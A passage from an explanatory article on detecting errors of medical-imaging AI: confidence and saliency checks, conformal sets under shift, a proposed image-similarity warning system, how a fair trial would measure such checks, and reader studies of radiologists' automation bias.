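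Newer results agree with those. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best across settings. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria measured how good the simple score is. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and tested them on new NIH patients and on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about 12 findings.

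Between 47% and 66% of the networks' findings were false alarms. Confidence separated true findings from false alarms with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the network and hospital. Even among the more confident half of the convolutional network's findings in Hanoi, 42% were false alarms, compared with 57% of all its findings there.

Confidence was more informative about "no finding" results, the kind the woman with the cough received. For the convolutional network, the AUC for detecting a missed finding was between 0.70 and 0.84. Missed findings tended to have scores just below the threshold, so her doctor would learn more from the score and the result than from the result alone. The calculation pools common and rare findings, so the AUC for a single finding, such as a nodule, could be lower or higher.

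How useful a score's distance from the threshold is also depends on where the threshold is set. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was 0.8%, or about one case in 121, compared with 42% at the NIH. It still ranked the patients reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83. A hospital in that position needs to correct the threshold using its own labelled images before the distance is of much use.

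Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to test saliency maps, heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the result. A doctor might catch an error if the heatmap highlights areas outside the chest. The researchers therefore measured how concentrated each map was on the chest and added this measure to a check that used confidence. For a check calibrated at the NIH, the data rule out an AUC improvement of more than 0.011 at any of the hospitals.

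Adding the heatmaps made the convolutional network's check worse in Hanoi. Among NIH findings with similar confidence, heatmaps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more common when the finding was wrong, so the check treated them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, they were more common when the finding was correct. A check calibrated at one hospital can therefore be misleading at another. For most false alarms, the heatmap looked as plausible as for a correct finding, because whatever caused the error was usually also in the chest.

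### Conformal sets on shifted images

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that conformal sets contained the true answer at the guaranteed rate on medical images from the same source as the calibration images, but less often on images from a different source. The guarantee also failed when the researchers kept the source the same and changed only how common each diagnosis was.

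How often the sets contain the true answer depends on the mix of diagnoses. Suppose they contain it for 92% of healthy patients and 72% of diseased ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, the average is the promised 90%. At a clinic where half of them have it, the average falls to 82%, although the software treats every image as before. Calculating separate cutoffs for diseased and healthy patients would prevent this particular failure. For images from a new source, the paper itself suggests recalibrating with a representative set of local images, which a hospital can do if it has enough images with known answers.

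*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) used microscope images of lymph nodes and varied the share that came from an unfamiliar source. All the methods it compared, old and new, kept the average rate at 90%. Even with that average, the rate on the unfamiliar images can be much lower.

The same paper tested for such differences on everyday photographs, some of them artificially corrupted. For each photograph, the researchers found the 50 most similar ones by the network's features and calculated how often the network was right about them. Where it was often wrong, standard conformal sets contained the true answer less often than the stated rate, even though they met that rate on average across all photographs. The paper's new methods came closer to the stated rate for those photographs without making the sets larger on average, because they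 returned more possible answers where the network was unreliable and fewer where it was reliable. The methods could also suit medical images, but this test does not establish that they work for them.

### Coleman's Digital Similarity Analysis

Coleman's proposal belongs with the distance checks. Before a device processes a patient's image, Digital Similarity Analysis would compare the image with the device's training and validation images. The software would combine four comparisons into one score:

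- how similar the image is to the training images as a whole;
- what percentage of the training images are highly similar to it;
- how similar it is to the validation images as a whole;
- how similar it is to the single closest validation image.

Coleman gives the validation images more weight because the manufacturer used them to check that the finished device works. The influence of a training image is harder to judge because it depends on how far the algorithm moved the parameters at each step and how many times it went through the data, which only the manufacturer knows.

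If the score marks the image as an outlier, the physician can choose not to use the device, seek additional confirmation of its output, or use it but put less confidence in the result. Coleman states that an outlier score means images of this kind were poorly represented when the manufacturer trained or validated the device, not that the device is predicted to fail.

The proposed analysis needs no diagnosis for the new patient and responds to the scanner and the technician's technique as well as to anatomy. Hospitals would send images to a secure service run by the manufacturer or an outside vendor, so the development images could stay confidential. One product could serve many devices, which Coleman hopes would make it affordable for rural hospitals.

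A similarity score would probably work best when the equipment changes the whole image, as the sharp reconstruction kernel did in the Tianjin experiment. Software can easily measure sharpness, so the score could have warned the hospital if the development images included few sharp scans. The pancreatic cancers that the Taiwanese network missed in American patients are a harder case, because a tumour smaller than 2 cm changes very little of a CT scan. A scan with a missed tumour might look like hundreds of others in the development data.

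Coleman reports no tests, but he says that testing is needed to establish how dissimilar an image must be before the software warns the physician. This threshold could determine whether the product is usable. If the developer sets it so that 5% of the validation images would count as outliers, and a hospital then buys a new scanner, nearly every image from that scanner might exceed the threshold. The warnings would then reflect the change of scanner and would not distinguish one patient from another.

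Coleman lists existing algorithms that might supply the comparisons. The structural similarity index compares brightness and contrast, and was originally used to measure how much an image had lost through compression. Others recognize the same features at a different size or angle. He cites the algorithms' success at tasks such as face recognition and finding duplicate photographs. But images of two healthy chests are never duplicates, so the software would have to ignore the many harmless differences between them and respond to the few that mislead a particular device.

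The device's own features would be a more natural basis for such a check, but Coleman avoids them to protect trade secrets and keep the product cheap. He argues that the device derives its features from basic visual attributes that general software can also measure. Even if he is right, measuring those attributes may not be enough, because two devices can react differently to the same image. In one of his own arrangements, the manufacturer hosts the analysis and could therefore use the device's features without revealing them. Success would still be far from certain, because the Mahalanobis distance was a mediocre detector of failures in tests by Zenk and colleagues, even though it used the network's own features.

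The four comparisons also leave out whether the device was right about the similar validation images, which the manufacturer knows. If an X-ray closely resembled 50 validation images and the device had been wrong about 20 of them, Digital Similarity Analysis would still classify the X-ray as familiar and give no warning. Counting the errors among similar images, as *Audited Conformal Prediction* did with photographs, would make better use of the validation set and require no additional data. Counting errors would fail for images that resemble nothing in the set, but Coleman's original score would still be useful for those, so a developer could combine the two.

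Every warning also takes somebody's time. The best check in the liver study gave about 3.5 unnecessary warnings for each correct one, and the ratio gets worse as failures become rarer. If a device were wrong about five in 1,000 patients, a check with the same specificity and perfect sensitivity would give about 124 warnings, of which one in 25 would be correct. For the woman with the cough, confirming the result might require a CT scan, which costs money and exposes her to radiation. Not using the device could also harm her if the radiologist alone is even less accurate on images like hers.

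### What a fair trial would measure

Coleman suggests a pilot project in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million veterans at 1,380 facilities. For a fair test, the developer would have to finalize the software and its threshold beforehand, and the hospitals should not have supplied images used to develop the device or the check. The investigators would run the check on every patient and establish the correct diagnosis in the same way whether or not the check gave a warning. If they investigated only the patients with warnings, they would not find the errors that the check missed.

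The basic results would be the share of the device's errors that had a warning, the share of correct outputs that had one, and the device's error rates on images with and without a warning. Investigators should report these results separately for each scanner and hospital, because a check that only detects images from unfamiliar hospitals could look good in pooled figures, much as the pneumonia network did when Zech and colleagues combined patients from two hospitals.

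Tests of Digital Similarity Analysis should also compare it with the device's own confidence, which is already available. For a fair comparison, both checks should flag the same number of patients. If each flags 5% of patients and confidence catches more errors, Digital Similarity Analysis has no value as a replacement, though it might still catch errors that confidence misses. A check that combines the two would then have to catch more errors than confidence alone, a test that the heatmaps failed.

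The trial would need many more errors than the liver study had. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 5% of errors, investigators need at least 59 errors, and the check must catch all of them. At the liver software's failure rate, collecting 59 errors would take about 1,800 scans. In the earlier nodule example, 1.4% of "no finding" results were wrong, so investigators would need about 4,300 patients with that result and a reliable diagnosis for each.

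A check that detects errors well may still not help patients, because the benefit depends on what physicians do after a warning. Investigators could show physicians the warnings for a randomly chosen half of the patients, then compare correct diagnoses, additional tests and reading time between the two groups. The comparison should include patients whose images triggered no warning, since physicians who rely on the check may read those images less carefully.

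## Reader studies of how clinicians handle wrong outputs

*Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) notes that approved products do not yet widely include measures of uncertainty or flags for unusual images, which could warn doctors about a doubtful result. Hospitals therefore rely on the clinician, who sees both the image and the output, to notice when the device is wrong about a patient. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the hope that clinicians and devices will catch each other's errors, but adds that recent studies give reason to doubt this.

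The main reason to doubt that clinicians will catch wrong outputs is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Investigators measure it in reader studies. Typically, radiologists read a set of images without AI, wait several weeks so that they forget the cases, and read the same images again with AI. The investigators know the correct answers, so they can analyse the images the AI got wrong separately. Because a good device makes few errors, investigators usually select images on which it failed, or alter some of its outputs without telling the readers.

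### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, the radiologists saw a category suggested by a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

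| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers never rated the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging mentions. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The difference between the groups is more informative, because all three did about equally well with correct suggestions, but the most experienced readers did much better than the others with wrong ones.

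*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real errors made by a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on points in these images slightly less often with the software, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

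Another 14 mammograms came from healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged. Readers' specificity on these rose from 21% to 39%, even though copying the software would have led them to raise more false alarms. Low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three places with scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, and two did so with it. The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. That would have lowered their sensitivity too, so the software may not have caused the entire 32-point fall.

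False alarms seem to mislead inexperienced readers most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. In readings of those scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. An experienced reader can examine a marked spot and reject it, but has no mark to check when the software misses a cancer.

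Errors in the reference answers can make automation bias look more common than it is. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants appeared to accept wrong AI outputs in 15.6% of readings. With an independent radiologist reference, the figure was 7.8%, partly because some participants had agreed with an AI that was right. In all the remaining cases, participants accepted the AI's failure to detect disease. Readers may therefore be least likely to catch a wrong "no finding", the error that would matter to the woman with the cough.

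### Uneven benefit among radiologists

Average accuracy can also hide differences between the people using the device. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 chest X-ray findings, with and without AI. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's estimate and the reference probability, on a scale of 0 to 100.

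With AI, the change in radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. Some of that spread is due to chance, but after a statistical correction for it, error still fell by about 0.5 points on average for the half of the radiologists with the better results and rose by about 0.4 for the other half. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would improve.

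Yu and colleagues found that radiologists with larger unaided errors did not reliably gain more from AI. They measured skill and improvement on separate cases. Using the same cases for both makes these radiologists appear to gain more, because someone who does badly on a case by bad luck will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI.

How much the AI helped depended strongly on its accuracy. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 assessments, their error rose by 17 points.

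When the AI moderately underestimated a probability, the radiologists' error still fell by two to three points, but equally large overestimates increased it. This seems to conflict with the mammography results, in which missed cancers did the most harm. If the radiologists' own estimates were often too high, an underestimate from the AI could have pulled them closer to the reference. Yu and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data how the AI influenced the readers' thinking.

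Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined 227 radiologists from the same data collection but counted yes/no decisions instead. Accuracy averaged 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy, when the other trait was held constant. These associations were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points per standard deviation, and neither was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. A hospital can't yet use such traits to decide who should work with a device, but it can measure each radiologist's results with and without the device on suitable cases, as Yu and colleagues suggest.

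AI can also make readers' interpretations more alike. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes a study in which 15 physicians read breast ultrasound images. With AI, their average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, and a measure of agreement between them rose from 0.54 to 0.68. More consistent readings are usually welcome, but if two radiologists see the same wrong output, the second is a less independent check on the first.

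### Displayed confidence, heatmaps and withheld outputs

According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested displayed confidence in breast cancer decisions. Participants agreed with the AI less often and took slightly longer when its confidence was low. Their performance fell by a small but statistically significant amount when confidence was high, perhaps because they relied too much on an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Displayed confidence can therefore help only if it tends to be low for wrong outputs, which is often not true of diagnostic networks.

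AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues tested the effects of heatmaps and reading order. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Readers followed the altered recommendations 36.1% of the time when they saw the AI's advice first, and changed their assessment to match them 33.9% of the time when they made their own assessment first.

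With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the readers only saw heatmaps in the last session, when they were viewing the mammograms for the third time. The researchers had also altered the recommendations rather than the network, so a heatmap may have conflicted with the false advice. If the network itself had made the error, the heatmap would often have fit it.

Hospitals could also withhold doubtful outputs. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). In the study, 259 clinicians made treatment decisions from written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The AI estimated the probability of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. When an estimate was doubtful, one group saw a message in its place saying that the model was deferring to the clinician.

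| | Clinician alone | Wrong output shown | Output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding outputs prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra omissions. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the disease was present, but some may have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent. The estimates that remained on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. Omissions rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the groups also differed in age, sex and training.

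The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the software hid every wrong estimate and few correct ones. A real check would have to work without the diagnoses and would do worse. The result also affects the earlier example, in which a hospital used a device only on typical images and found 884 of every 1,000 cancers. That figure assumed that radiologists detect 80% of cancers on the remaining images, as they would without AI. If withholding the output lowered their sensitivity on those images by 11 percentage points, the hospital would find 851. That is still more than the 800 found without the device, but about two-fifths of the gain would be lost.

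Coleman's proposed warning would leave the output on the screen and mark the image as unlike the development data. The experiments with displayed confidence and withheld outputs do not show how readers would respond to this warning or how much time it would add.

### What enriched test sets cannot show

Investigators enrich a test set with diseased patients so that readers see enough of them, but this also changes how readers interpret the images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared new readings of 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, with the original readings.

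| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |

Nobody had told the study readers how common cancer was in the set, but they probably realized that it was common and flagged more women than usual. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening and seems to have brought the number they flagged back towards normal. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. The net loss of 23 is measured against unaided reading that flagged more women than any screening programme could sustain.

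In North American screening, about 0.4% of women have cancer. Readers miss more cancers when cancer is rarer, as the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe explains in *Diagnostic Imaging* (2025). AI errors are also much rarer in practice than in these experiments. Readers might become suspicious of a device that is often wrong but careless with one that has been right for months. In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in a system they have come to trust. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of representative local cases.

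Automation bias is compatible with the overall gains that screening trials have found. Suppose the software misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 100 falls by 32 percentage points, so they miss 32 more cancers. They still find more cancers in total if the software raises their sensitivity on the other 900 by more than 3.6 points.

Reading times from studies are equally hard to apply to routine work. In the Swedish study, the average time for two readers to assess a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI. In the NHS study, the median reading time with AI was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. In another experiment, reported by RSNA, 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI, but there was no evidence that their reading time changed.

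### One X-ray with metal in it

These experiments measured how clinicians respond to a device's outputs, not whether they read or understand its documentation. Coleman expects doctors to neglect the documentation, but his comparison with drug labels is only indirect evidence. In an informative survey, researchers would give radiologists a real device's documentation and a patient's image, then ask them whether the validation results apply to that patient.

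Suppose the woman with the cough has metal rods in her spine from an old operation. The device returns "no finding", and its demographic summary shows that half of the validation patients were women and many were around 60. This removes the concern that women her age might be missing from the data, but it doesn't show the radiologist how the rods affect the device's accuracy. The overall sensitivity of 90%, even with a narrow confidence interval, doesn't show this either if few validation patients had metal in their chests.

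It would be more useful to know whether the instructions exclude patients with metal hardware and, among validation patients with both hardware and a nodule, how many the device flagged. The score would also help, especially if it is just below the threshold. The position of the rods matters most if they cover part of the lung, because neither the device nor the radiologist can find a nodule hidden behind them. Her cough and smoking history affect her risk of cancer, even if they don't change the device's accuracy.

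The earlier validation table gives a rough range for that risk. If 10% of patients like her have a nodule and the rods do not affect the device, her risk after "no finding" is 1.4%. If the rods make the output worthless, her risk stays at 10%. If specificity stays at 80%, her risk exceeds 5% when the device's sensitivity on images like hers is below about 62%. A doctor who orders a CT scan when the risk is above 5% therefore only has to judge whether that sensitivity is more likely to be above or below 62%.

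The radiologist should read the X-ray before opening the output, as Pesapane advises in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* His own experiment suggests this offers limited protection, because readers often abandoned a correct first assessment. She should therefore also write hers down. If she has no evidence that the device works with hardware like the patient's rods, she can disregard the "no finding" rather than treat it as weak reassurance. If the rods hide part of the lung, she can say so in her report and recommend a side view or a CT scan.
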